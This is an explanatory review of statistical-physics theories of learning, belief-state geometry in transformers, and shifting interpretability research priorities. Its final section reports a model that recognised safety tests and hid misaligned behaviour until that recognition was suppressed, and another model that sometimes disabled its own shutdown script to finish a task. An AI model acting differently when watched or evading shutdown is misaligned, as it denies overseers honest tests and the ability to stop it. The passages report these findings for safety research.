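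*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* compares several ways of choosing data for one task. The researchers trained a transformer to generate 16-by-16 grids of filled and empty cells in which a connected path of filled cells runs from bottom to top. They varied the probability $h$ that a cell is filled, keeping only grids that had such a path. Most cells don't affect whether a path exists, so the researchers isolated the predictions for critical cells, which must be filled for the grid to have a path. The susceptibility from these cells was larger at low $h$, which suggested that sparse grids would teach the model more about paths. New models did learn faster when trained mostly on sparse grids, and more slowly when trained mostly on dense ones.

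Neither the loss nor the size of its gradient pointed clearly to sparse grids. Of the three alternatives, the dot product between the gradient on grids with a given $h$ and the gradient on critical cells came closest. It ranked the values of $h$ consistently throughout training, but it changed sign twice while the model was learning about paths and separated the values less cleanly. Because it needs no posterior sampling, it would also be a useful baseline for the bracket and language-model experiments.

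## What can statistical physics explain about learning?

Susceptibilities come from the physics of magnets, where physicists predict a magnet's behaviour without following each atom. Since the 1980s, physicists have applied the same approach to neural networks. They try to predict averages over many weights, neurons or training runs, and to find the conditions under which those averages change suddenly.

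### The dictionary

Suppose training is noisy and lasts until the starting weights no longer matter. In the simplest models, the probability of finding the network at weights $\theta$ then has the form that physicists use for matter at temperature $T$:

$$P(\theta)=\frac{e^{-E(\theta)/T}}{Z}.$$

Here $E$ is the total training loss and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* (Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby, 1992) presents a theory based on this distribution. When $T=1$ and $E$ includes the prior, the distribution is the Bayesian posterior.

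| Physics | Learning |
|---|---|
| Energy | Training loss |
| Temperature | Strength of the noise in training |
| Entropy | Logarithm of the number, or volume, of weight settings with a given property |
| Order parameter | An average that describes the state of the network |

Weights with the lowest loss are individually the most probable, but there may be very few of them. Let $R$ be an order parameter, $E(R)$ the typical loss of networks with that value, and $S(R)$ their entropy. There are about $e^{S(R)}$ such networks, each with a probability proportional to $e^{-E(R)/T}$, so the most probable value of $R$ is the one with the lowest

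$$F(R)=E(R)-T\,S(R).$$

Physicists call this the free energy. Dividing it by $T$ gives the free energy used in singular learning theory, which is the negative logarithm of a region's total weight.

Small differences in $F/T$ per weight add up in a network with many weights. With 1,000 weights, a difference of 0.05 per weight makes one value of $R$ about $5\times10^{21}$ times as probable as another. A theory can therefore predict $R$ almost with certainty, even though it can't predict any single weight.

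Physicists usually let the number of weights and examples grow together, with a fixed ratio $\alpha$ of examples to weights. *Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas* (2017) contrasts this with uniform-convergence bounds, which fix the set of classifiers while the data grow. These upper limits on the error fall smoothly, but the error itself may not.

### A student and a teacher

To calculate the entropy, physicists need a task whose correct rule they know exactly. In a teacher-student model, a network with fixed weights (the teacher) labels random inputs, and a second network (the student) learns from the labels. In *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks*, Kinzel (1997) credits Elizabeth Gardner with pioneering the statistical mechanics of learning from examples and describes a simple case that Seung and colleagues analysed.

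Both networks are perceptrons, which add up their inputs with $N$ weights and output the sign of the sum. Every weight is either +1 or −1. The order parameter is the overlap between the student's weights $W_i$ and the teacher's weights $B_i$:

$$R=\frac1N\sum_i B_iW_i.$$

The overlap is 1 if all the weights agree and 0 if half of them do. On a new random input, the student disagrees with the teacher with probability $\arccos(R)/\pi$. Counting the students with overlap $R$ gives the entropy per weight,

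$$S(R)=-\frac{1+R}{2}\ln\frac{1+R}{2}-\frac{1-R}{2}\ln\frac{1-R}{2}.$$

If the noise is strong and there are enough examples to make up for it, the free energy per weight, divided by $T$, is

$$f(R)=\frac{\alpha}{T}\cdot\frac{\arccos R}{\pi}-S(R).$$

The perfect student has $f=0$ however many examples there are, because it makes no errors and only one set of weights achieves this. It competes with a huge number of imperfect students:

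| $\alpha/T$ | Error of the most probable imperfect students | Their $f$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 39% | −0.24 |
| 1.69 | 30% | 0.00 |
| 2.00 | 24% | 0.08 |

Below 1.69 examples per weight, the imperfect students are more probable because there are so many of them. Just above it, the perfect student is more probable, so the expected error jumps from 30% to zero. Physicists call this a first-order phase transition. Between 1.69 and 2.08, the imperfect students still occupy a local minimum of $f$, and training can get stuck there, much as very pure water can stay liquid below its freezing point. Without noise, the transition comes at about 1.245 examples per weight, according to *Statistical mechanics of continual learning* (2022).

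The jump occurs because the weights are discrete. "Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas" compares this perceptron with one whose weights can vary continuously. For small errors $\varepsilon$, the entropy per weight of the continuous version is roughly $\ln\varepsilon$ plus a constant, so it falls without limit as the student approaches the teacher. In noise-free training, the most probable error maximises $\ln\varepsilon-\alpha\varepsilon$, which gives $\varepsilon=1/\alpha$. The error therefore falls smoothly as data is added, halving each time the amount of data doubles.

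With weights of ±1, far fewer students are close to the teacher. At an error of 1% and one example per weight, the extra entropy is about 0.002 per weight, while the errors lower the log-probability of fitting the examples by 0.010 per weight. Learning is therefore less likely to produce a slightly wrong student than one that matches the teacher exactly.

The student's overlap with the teacher can also jump in networks with more layers. *Jamming in multilayer supervised learning models* (2018) describes this in a parity machine, which multiplies the signs of three or more hidden units. The typical overlap is zero with few examples and jumps at a certain amount of data, but the paper calls this jump "only theoretically possible". It also describes a metastable state in which the student keeps memorizing its examples.

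In these models, the student can copy the teacher exactly, which is rarely possible in real tasks. Seung and colleagues found that when the student can't represent the rule, the simple approximations generally predict the wrong learning curves, and the loss can have many minima separated by high barriers. The physicists' standard calculations are also often not rigorous. In *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, Haussler, Kearns and colleagues developed a rigorous theory whose bounds can reproduce phase transitions and can be considerably tighter than those based on the VC dimension. Researchers still use the teacher-student approach. For example, *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2026) measures learning by the same kind of overlap.

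### Learning in steps

The calculations so far describe where training ends if it lasts long enough, but not the order in which a network learns things. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) works out this order for networks without nonlinear functions, including a two-layer network that computes $W_2W_1x$.

Singular value decomposition splits the correlation between inputs and outputs into modes. Each mode links a pattern in the input to a pattern in the output with some strength $s$. In data about living things, for instance, a strong mode might separate animals from plants, and a weaker one birds from fish.

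Let $a$ and $b$ be the sizes of a mode's weights in the first and second layers, so that the network reproduces the mode with strength $u=ab$. If the inputs are uncorrelated and the starting weights line up with the modes, the modes don't affect one another, and gradient descent with very small steps gives

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt}=b\,(s-ab),\qquad \tau\frac{db}{dt}=a\,(s-ab),$$

where $\tau$ is the inverse of the learning rate. If $a$ and $b$ start out equal, these combine into

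$$\tau\frac{du}{dt}=2u\,(s-u).$$

The speed is proportional to $u$, so a mode that starts near zero grows slowly at first, then quickly, and slows down again as it approaches $s$. Starting from $u_0$, it is half learned at time

$$t_{1/2}=\frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\!\Big(\frac{s}{u_0}-1\Big).$$

With $u_0=0.001$ and $\tau=1$, a mode of strength 4 reaches this point at 1.04 and a mode of strength 1 at 3.45. If the loss is half the sum of the squared errors in the two strengths, it falls in two steps:

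| Time | Mode of strength 4 | Mode of strength 1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 8.50 |
| 1.04 | 2.00 | 0.01 | 2.49 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 3.45 | 4.00 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 |

The steps come from having two layers. In a one-layer network, the speed would be proportional to $s-u$, and both modes would be half learned at about 0.69.

Saxe and colleagues found that these solutions also reasonably approximated networks that started from small random weights. They saw a nonlinear network learn the same task in a similar way, but they warn that this probably depends on the problem. A linear network can only compute what a single matrix can, so the theory predicts the timing of learning in a case where the final mechanism is simple.

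### Fixed and learned features

Theorists can also keep the nonlinear functions and instead make the network linear in its parameters. They replace it with its first-order approximation around the starting parameters $\theta_0$:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;\theta)=f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)^\top(\theta-\theta_0).$$

Simon and colleagues explain that this becomes accurate for very wide networks if the output weights start at a size proportional to $1/\sqrt{\text{width}}$. With so many neurons, tiny changes to each weight add up to a large change in the output, and the neurons' responses hardly move from where they started. Training then amounts to linear regression on fixed features. Theorists can predict the average test error of such a network from the neural tangent kernel, which measures how similar two inputs are to the network:

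$$K(x,x')=\sum_i\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial\theta_i}\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial\theta_i},$$

with one term per parameter and all the derivatives at $\theta_0$.

Theorists call this regime lazy. Mechanistic interpretability would have little to find in a lazy network, because the hidden features remain those of a random network. Theory that assumes this regime also often overestimates how much data a network needs.

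If the output weights instead shrink in proportion to $1/\text{width}$, the other weights have to move further, and the features change even when the width is infinite. This is the rich regime. Simon and colleagues illustrate the difference by training a student of 200 ReLU neurons to match a teacher of three, changing only the scale of the student's output. When they multiplied the output by 0.1, the student's neurons grew and clustered around the teacher's directions, whereas at 30 they hardly moved, although the loss still fell.

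This theory led to the maximal update parameterisation, a set of scaling rules that preserve feature learning at every width. Under these rules, the best learning rate is nearly the same for narrow and wide networks, so engineers can tune it on a small model and reuse it on a large one.

### Grokking as a phase transition

Mechanistic work on grokking explained the jump from memorising to generalising only in hindsight, using measures based on the finished circuit. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, tried to derive the jump from a statistical-physics theory of feature learning. They studied networks that had been trained with noise to equilibrium, so in their theory the jump comes from changing the amount of data, the noise or the width rather than from longer training.

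In their first task, the teacher computes one weighted sum $z$ of 150 random inputs and outputs $z-0.3(z^3-3z)$. The order parameter is the overlap between a neuron's weights and the teacher's. In the limit they consider, each neuron depends on the others only through the error that the whole network still makes, so the problem reduces to the free energy of a single neuron. As data increase or noise decreases, the network passes through three phases:

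1. Every neuron's overlap fluctuates around zero.
2. Some neurons have an overlap near 1 or −1, while the rest stay around zero.
3. All neurons align with the teacher.

Rubin and colleagues compare the second phase to water vapour under compression. Rising pressure makes droplets form, but each droplet relieves some of the pressure, so vapour and droplets coexist for a while. In the network, neurons that align with the teacher reduce the remaining error, which reduces the advantage of aligning more neurons.

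Rubin and colleagues checked the theory by training ensembles of 200 networks at several sizes, starting from 700 neurons and 3,000 examples. As predicted, the transition became sharper as they scaled up the networks. Below the critical noise level, the networks began to learn the cubic part of the rule. A theory with fixed features predicts that this would take about 500,000 examples. Rubin and colleagues suggest that the networks find the right direction from the easy linear part and reuse it to learn the cubic part, but they haven't proved that this changes how the amount of data needed grows with problem size.

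They also applied the theory to modular addition with $p=401$. As the noise variance falls, the mixed phase starts at about 0.227 and ends at about 0.175, and the remaining error shrinks by 30% over that range. The neurons that specialise have cosine weights, as earlier experiments found. They therefore derived from theory the wave-like features that Nanda and colleagues found by inspecting a network.

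Because the theory describes equilibrium, it can't predict the epoch at which test accuracy will jump, so it leaves out the delay that gave grokking its name. Rubin and colleagues also acknowledge that their approximation removes the gap between training and test performance, although they observed the same change in features in networks that had limited data and showed the gap.

### The order of the Fourier features

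Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, describe the course of training itself. They consider two-layer networks with very small starting weights. Initially all neurons are dormant, meaning that they are too small to affect the output. The usefulness of a dormant neuron $i$ depends on how well its output $f_i$ matches the remaining error $r$:

$$\mathcal U_i(\theta)=\mathbb E_x\big[\langle f_i(x;\theta),\,r(x)\rangle\big].$$

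Training then repeats three steps:

1. Each dormant neuron turns towards the direction with the highest utility. While it is tiny, it turns much faster than it grows.
2. Neurons with a higher utility grow faster, and the first to reach a certain size becomes active.
3. The active neurons adjust together until the loss stops falling, which leaves a new remaining error for the dormant neurons.

The loss stays flat during the first two steps of the procedure and drops in the third. Kunin and colleagues prove that, for one simple class of linear networks, the procedure matches gradient descent with infinitesimal steps as the starting weights approach zero. For the networks that Saxe and colleagues studied, the match is a conjecture that agrees with experiments, and there is still no general proof.

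They then apply the procedure to modular addition, in a network whose neurons square their input. They represent the number $a$ as a fixed pattern of $p$ numbers shifted by $a$ places. They prove that a dormant neuron has the highest utility when its weights are cosines at the pattern's strongest frequency. Learning this frequency removes it from the remaining error, and the next strongest takes its place. The network should therefore learn frequencies in decreasing order of strength.

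For example, they chose a pattern with $p=20$ and frequencies 1, 3 and 5, with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5. Each frequency contributes its squared strength divided by $p$ to the loss, so the loss should fall from 6.56 to 1.56, then to 0.31 and finally to 0. Gradient descent closely followed the predicted sequence, and the 18 neurons split into groups, each with its own frequency.

With the usual encoding, which gives each number its own input, all frequencies are equally strong, so the theory predicts no order among them. It therefore can't explain why Nanda and colleagues' transformer learned frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The random starting weights may determine which frequencies are learned, as in the lottery-ticket account of modular addition. The theory also suggests why simple networks without attention can use every frequency, since bringing a squared-error loss to zero requires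 all of them. The transformer was trained with a different loss and with weight decay, and it worked well with five frequencies.

Kunin and colleagues say the main limitation is the restriction to two layers. Loss curves in practice also often have no visible steps, though Kunin and colleagues suggest that a smooth curve could be the sum of many small steps.

### A mechanics of learning

In April 2026, Simon, Kunin and their co-authors argued that such results are the beginnings of one theory, which they propose calling learning mechanics. They say it should start from the equations of training and predict coarse, average quantities precisely enough that experiments could prove it wrong. They don't want it to describe everything, and they expect it to fail for many small or handcrafted networks.

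Their evidence includes solvable models, infinite-width limits and rules for choosing training settings, like those above. It also includes simple laws found by measurement. For example, test loss falls as a power of model size, data and computation, although no theory can yet reliably predict the exponents in realistic settings.

Another law concerns the sharpness of the loss, its largest curvature in any direction. When gradient descent uses the whole data set for each step, the sharpness typically rises to about $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and then hovers there. For a learning rate of 0.01, this value is 200. In a direction with curvature $h$, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1-\eta h$, so if $h$ exceeds $2/\eta$, the weights overshoot the minimum by more each time. These growing oscillations push the weights towards flatter regions, which explains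 why the sharpness hovers. Theorists understand the initial rise less well.

The last kind of evidence is that networks with different architectures, training data or even kinds of input often learn similar representations, and the similarity tends to increase as networks get larger and perform better. Simon and colleagues take this as a sign that a simple explanation exists, but note that the result depends on how researchers measure similarity.

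They compare learning mechanics to physics and interpretability to biology, and propose that researchers in the two fields help each other. Theorists would work out how training produces mechanisms and when interpretability's assumptions hold, for instance that features are directions or that only a few are active at once. They hope this account would play the role that evolution plays in biology. Interpretability researchers would supply phenomena to explain, as already happened with Fourier features, which people found in trained networks before theorists derived them. A formal definition of "feature" is still an open problem.

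### PIRAMID

The AI safety organisation Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt) has set up a research division, PIRAMID, to develop interpretability based on statistical physics. According to its 2026 plan, a trained network's individual weights are too irregular to reason about directly, while its loss and benchmark scores don't show the structure that matters. The division therefore looks for statistics at a level between these two, such as order parameters during training or the way groups of features change.

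Dmitry Vaintrob's team, one of three at PIRAMID, works on learning theory and wants a statistical definition of a feature. Within a few months of the plan, it hoped to take one statistic from a toy model to a real one and use it to predict and explain a change in generalisation or capability. Andrew Mack's team, another of the three, builds interpretability tools and intends to test them on practical tasks such as detecting backdoors.

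The third team, led by Ari Brill, generates artificial data with a known hierarchy of features. It uses models from percolation theory, which describes how randomly filled sites join into clusters. Researchers can then check whether a tool recovers the known hierarchy, which they can't do with natural text. The team aims to turn these data sets into a public benchmark within a year. The benchmark would address a weakness of current methods, some of which find plausible features even in random networks.

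The division also draws on work by outside physicists. At a PrincInt workshop in April 2026, Kunin discussed extending alternating gradient flows to other groups, and Rubin presented mean-field theory, the approximation behind the grokking results, as a way to select the most likely circuits.

### Is this the right level of description?

The models that theorists have solved here are all far simpler than a language model. The most detailed results concern two-layer networks trained on random numbers or complete addition tables. Simon and colleagues agree that building up to language models will take a long time, but argue that theories of small pieces are already useful. They cite scaling rules, optimisers and methods for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data. These successes mostly help people train models or attribute outputs to data, so they are weak evidence that the same approach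 will explain which algorithm a model runs.

Averages may also leave out which algorithm a network learned. A statistic that records only the strength of each frequency could be nearly the same for the clock and pizza networks. Zhong and colleagues could choose a quantity that separates the two because they already knew both algorithms. In the bracket experiments, an average over training runs would hide that different starting weights could lead to different rules.

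Simon and colleagues expect learning mechanics to be too low-level to answer questions about meaning, which they leave to interpretability. PIRAMID has the more ambitious goal of finding statistics detailed enough to reveal the mechanism. The work on modular addition gives this approach some support, since its order parameters describe the frequencies that the neurons use. But researchers already knew from dissecting networks that they should track frequencies. Nobody knows which quantities to track for most behaviours of a language model.

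A third objection is that theorists should start from the data. Zhang and colleagues' networks generalised from real labels but not from random ones, although only the data differed. In alternating gradient flows, the strengths of the frequencies in the input pattern determine the order of learning. Simon and colleagues reply that the field needs theories of both the structure in data and how a network learns it. Their student network with 200 neurons supports this, because on the same data it either learned the teacher's features or left its own almost unchanged, depending on the scale of its output.

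## Can the data predict the geometry inside a network?

Computational mechanics, a branch of physics, studies what information about the past a predictor must keep to predict the future as well as possible. If training pushes a network towards optimal prediction, researchers may be able to calculate from the data what its activations should look like before they examine them.

The calculation uses Bayes' rule to infer whatever produces the text, and the trained network itself would have to update that inference at every token. Singular learning theory also uses Bayes' rule, but there the uncertainty is about the network's parameters.

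### Hidden states and belief states

At each step, a hidden Markov source emits a token with probabilities that depend on its current hidden state, then moves to its next state at random. A predictor receives only the tokens, so the most it can compute about the current state is a probability distribution over the hidden states, called its belief state.

Suppose a source has two states, A and B, each of which persists with probability 0.9. A emits "1" with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and otherwise they emit "0". From even odds, seeing a 1 raises the probability of A to

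$$\frac{0.5\times0.8}{0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.2}=0.8.$$

The source may then switch, so the probability that it is in A for the next token is $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1=0.74$. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) explains that researchers should compare a network's activations with 0.74 rather than 0.8, because the network is about to predict the next token.

One formula covers both steps. Let $\eta$ be the belief state as a row of probabilities, and let $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ be the probability that a source in state $i$ emits token $x$ and moves to state $j$. After token $x$, the new belief state is

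$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1},$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the probabilities sum to one.

| Tokens so far | Probability of A | Probability that the next token is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| 1, 1 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| 1, 0 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| 0, 1 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The last two histories contain the same tokens in a different order, so counting tokens isn't enough for optimal prediction.

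Two histories can give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones. For example, a source called Random-Random-XOR repeatedly emits two random bits followed by their exclusive or. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, but the third depends on both. A predictor with only a running memory must therefore distinguish between all histories that give different predictions for any future token. This argument doesn't strictly apply to transformers, which can look back at earlier tokens.

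With three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. With more states, the triangle becomes a simplex, its equivalent in more dimensions. The belief states that a source can produce may form a fractal, because each token maps the whole set onto a smaller, distorted copy of itself. Suppose A and B emitted "1" with probabilities 0.95 and 0.05. The probability of A would then lie between 0.65 and 0.90 after a 1, and between 0.10 and 0.35 after a 0, with a gap in the middle. The token before that splits each range again, the upper one into 0.65–0.83 and 0.88–0.90, and so on for as far back as the history goes. (With 0.8 and 0.2, the copies overlap and leave no gaps.)

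### A fractal in the residual stream

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for these shapes in transformers with four layers and a 64-dimensional residual stream. Their main source, Mess3, has three states and three tokens. Each state persists with probability 0.9 and usually emits its own token. They calculated the exact belief state for every possible input and used linear regression to fit a map $b\approx Wa+c$ from activations $a$ to belief states $b$. Under this map, the final residual stream showed the predicted fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

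The map has many adjustable numbers, so they checked that it hadn't created the picture itself. The map's error fell during training as the network's predictions improved. A map fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs and fitted the map again, it sent every activation to the centre of the triangle.

The Mess3 result could have a simpler explanation. Its belief states and next-token probabilities determine each other, so any network that predicts the next token perfectly must contain the belief state in some form. Random-Random-XOR is a better test, since many of its 36 belief states give the same next-token prediction. No single layer represented the belief states well, but the activations of all layers together did. Distances between belief states in the network matched the true distances closely ($R^2=0.95$), and matched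 distances between next-token predictions much less well (0.31). The last layer is used only to predict the next token, so it can lose the distinctions between belief states that give the same prediction.

The network also didn't have to represent belief states linearly. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-set weights that solves Random-Random-XOR perfectly without a linear representation. The theory of optimal prediction doesn't explain why training found linear solutions.

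### How attention approximates the update

The update takes one token at a time, whereas an attention head adds up contributions from all earlier positions at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out the best a head could do if each token's contribution had to be independent of the other tokens:

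$$P(S_d)+\sum_{s\le d}\big[P(S_d\mid z_s)-P(S_d)\big].$$

Here $S_d$ is the hidden state at position $d$ and $z_s$ is the token at position $s$. In the two-state example, the latest token shifts the probability of A up or down by 0.24, and each earlier token shifts it by 0.8 times as much as the token after it. For the history 0, 1 the sum is $0.5-0.192+0.24=0.548$, close to the exact 0.567. For three 1s in a row the sum is 1.09, which is too large to be a probability, while the exact value is 0.86.

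For Mess3, the shrinking factor is $1-3x$, where $x$ is the probability of moving to each of the other two states. In a one-layer transformer trained with $x=0.15$, attention was multiplied by roughly the predicted 0.55 for each extra token of distance, and it hardly depended on which tokens were present. The activations after attention formed a fractal that matched the approximate formula, and the MLP then warped this fractal into the exact one. Piotrowski and colleagues did not work out how the MLP does this. The formula also fitted less well when the tokens were very informative about the state.

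If $x$ is above one third, the factor is negative, so a token's influence should alternate in sign with distance. Attention weights can't be negative, so one head should not be enough to produce both signs. Transformers with one head formed an incomplete geometry and predicted worse, while those with two heads used one for each sign and matched the theory. This is good evidence because it connects a property of the data to the number of heads the network needs. The decay of attention with distance is weaker evidence, since the researchers noticed it before they built the theory around it.

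### Several processes at once

Real data would have far too many combinations of hidden states to track together. Five independent processes with three states each have $3^5=243$ combinations, and a belief state over all of them varies in 242 dimensions. But five separate belief states need only two dimensions each, or ten in total. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether transformers use the single joint belief state or the five separate ones. They trained transformers on five processes of this size, combining the five outputs at each step into one of 432 tokens. The token labels didn't show that the tokens had parts.

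After training, 11 dimensions explained 95% of the variance in the activations, whereas the joint representation was predicted to need 135. The results were similar when the residual stream was wide enough to hold all 242 dimensions of the joint representation. Each process had its own subspace of about two dimensions, nearly at right angles to the others.

However, a simpler account also predicts few dimensions. When the processes are independent, a token's log-probability is a sum of five terms, and logits of that form need at most 12 dimensions in this experiment. A network that stored only its next-token prediction would therefore look much the same. In a second experiment, each process depended on the outputs of those before it, so the outputs separate less neatly, but the network still kept separate belief states.

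Shai and colleagues then replaced some tokens with random ones, which creates dependencies between the processes that separate belief states can't capture. The networks' representations still reached about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, and with enough noise they later expanded. With 20% of tokens randomised, the networks kept the belief states nearly separate, although they lost some accuracy by doing so. This suggests that training favours separate representations, at least early on.

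### Does the network use what the map finds?

The linear map is a probe, so it doesn't show that the network uses the belief state. In November, Emneby, Yocum and Allen tested whether it does, using the Mess3 network from the 2024 experiments (*Pretty Linear Liars*, 2026). They changed an activation so that the map would give a different belief state, then checked whether the network's predictions changed to match.

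With the ordinary regression map, almost nothing happened. The reason lies in how regression weights directions in the activations. For $n$ examples, a direction with variance $\sigma^2$ and covariance $c$ with the target gets the weight

$$w=\frac{c}{\sigma^2+\lambda/n},$$

where $\lambda$ is a penalty on large weights, and ordinary regression has $\lambda=0$. Suppose one direction has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1, and another barely varies, with a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Ordinary regression gives them weights of 0.25 and 10, so the second dominates. With $\lambda/n=0.1$, the weights are 0.24 and 0.01. In the Mess3 network, a single direction with almost no variance held more than 90% of the map's squared weight, and moving the activations along it had hardly any effect on the output.

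A map with a suitable penalty fitted the belief states about 40 times worse, but steered the predictions mostly as the theory implies. The network therefore does use directions that carry the belief state. But the fractal was visibly distorted along those directions, so part of the sharpness of the near-perfect 2024 picture came from directions that the network does not use. Emneby and colleagues also chose the penalty by its effect on steering. They made their changes just before the output, so their experiment shows that the output layer reads the belief state, but not that the network uses one belief state to compute the next.

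### From toy sources to language models

A language model must also infer what kind of source produced its prompt. Simplex (2025), the research group to which Shai belongs, illustrates this with 29 coins of evenly spaced biases. Suppose the prompt comes from the fair coin. An ideal predictor starts with even odds, which are correct for this coin. After one head, it shifts towards coins that favour heads and gives the next head a probability of 66%, so its expected loss rises from 1 bit to 1.07 before falling again. Simplex also found a temporary rise in loss in trained networks. The group regards learning from examples in the prompt as the same kind of inference, except that the model infers the task instead of the coin.

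In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave ordinary language models long sequences from hidden Markov sources. They could read the belief state from most layers of Qwen-3-1.7B. For one type of source, replacing the activation changed the prediction as expected in later layers but not in the first few, even though the belief state was already readable there. In OLMo-2-1B, the belief state was readable, but even replacing the whole residual vector did not change the prediction as expected.

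They conclude that these models don't perform exact step-by-step Bayesian updating. The best match was a predictor that adds up a learned contribution from each of the last few tokens. This is close to what Piotrowski and colleagues derived for a single attention layer, so the two results may describe the same approximation. The finding also means that a readable belief state is compatible with more than one algorithm.

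The geometry can also be curved. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. As the true mean varied, the activations traced a curved path. Moving an activation in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700 made the predicted distribution too wide along the way, whereas following the curved path largely preserved the distribution's shape. They found this path by measuring it rather than deriving it from the data beforehand.

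### Text without a known generator

Ordinary text has no known hidden states to compare with a network's geometry. Assuming that text comes from a hidden Markov source predicts nothing by itself, because such a source can produce any collection of sequences if it has enough states. For realistic data, the full simplex would also have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a network would have to compress it. The theory doesn't yet predict what the network should discard, although keeping separate belief states is one possible way to compress the simplex.

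One solution is to plant a hidden variable in the text. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write 400,000 short documents while steering it at each token along one of eight unrelated feature directions. The hidden variable was the active direction, which usually stayed the same and occasionally switched to one of its two neighbours on a ring. A new model with 110 million parameters, trained only on these documents, tracked the variable moderately well ($R^2=0.49$). A control model trained on text in which the variable could jump to any other state reached 0.41 on the same documents, so most of this score didn't depend on learning the ring structure.

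The arrangement of the eight states is better evidence. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each state, leaving out tokens after the first switch so that traces of neighbouring states couldn't create a ring. Of the 2,520 possible orders around a circle, the true one fitted best, while in the controls it ranked near the middle. The ring explained 38% of the variation between the averages. Jerpelea ran no interventions, so it is unclear whether the model uses the ring.

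*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched Gemma-2-9B, a model trained on ordinary text, for simplexes without knowing what they would represent. Position within the simplex predicted the next token better than any single feature did in 5 of 13 candidate groups of features and in none of three random groups. Steering was less convincing, with a best score of 0.42 for the candidates and 0.36 for the random groups. Levinson does not consider the groups confirmed as belief states, because nobody can check them against the true hidden variable.

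The clearest derivation from real text is about words, not belief states. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues found that how often two months appear together depends only on the interval between them. In a table of these frequencies, the main patterns are waves around the year, and the slowest two, a sine and a cosine, place the months on a circle. The shapes they calculated matched those in large language models. People had already seen the circle of months in language models, so this case explains a known shape, but the method could be applied to words that nobody has examined.

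To predict a network's geometry before examining it, researchers would choose a hidden variable, estimate from the training text how it changes from token to token, and write down what follows, including the number of dimensions, which contexts should coincide, and how much a given intervention should change the output. They would also need to fix the layer and regression method in advance and state what they would expect under a rival account, such as one in which the network stores only next-token probabilities. Jerpelea proposes a test of this kind on a real language model such as OLMo, perhaps with a variable from syntax.

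## Should research aim at complete understanding or useful tools?

Companies release language models long before anyone can derive their internal geometry from the training text, let alone recover their algorithms. Researchers disagree about how to respond. Some want tools that help with safety problems now, even if they explain little of the network. Others still aim for a complete account of how networks work, or think a theory of learning has to come first.

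### Why two teams changed course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team used to aim for complete reverse-engineering. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had switched to safety problems on which it could measure progress. They were disappointed with what ambitious work had achieved, including their own. Dictionaries still reproduced activations with large errors, and backup components made the results of interventions hard to interpret. Models had also begun to work through long chains of reasoning and use external tools, which existing methods handle poorly. They had also started to show behaviour that matters for safety, such as deception, so researchers had real cases to study.

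The team also thought it had measured the wrong thing. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, trying to make them reconstruct activations more accurately, but could not say what a smaller error would let anyone do. It learned more from practical tasks, where the autoencoders often performed worse than simpler methods. The team now starts with a goal for future models, then looks for a proxy task, which is a task on current models where success would indicate real progress towards that goal. It tries the simplest methods first.

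Its main example is a safety test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic found no misaligned behaviour, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers then calculated a direction from a single pair of prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations to suppress this recognition. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Their understanding of what was happening inside the model was very incomplete, and sparse autoencoders did no better than this one direction.

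Sometimes the team studies a model's behaviour without looking inside it. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

Nanda, Engels and colleagues warn that proxy tasks can mislead too. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes that it should lie would do well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. They call reverse-engineering one bet among several and would welcome a complicated method from singular learning theory if it worked on proxy tasks. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, reports the harsher verdict that the most ambitious vision of the field is probably dead.

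Anthropic's team has made a similar change. Full understanding had been its main aim, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written of the "tantalizing possibility" that people could understand AI systems before the systems became overwhelmingly powerful. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

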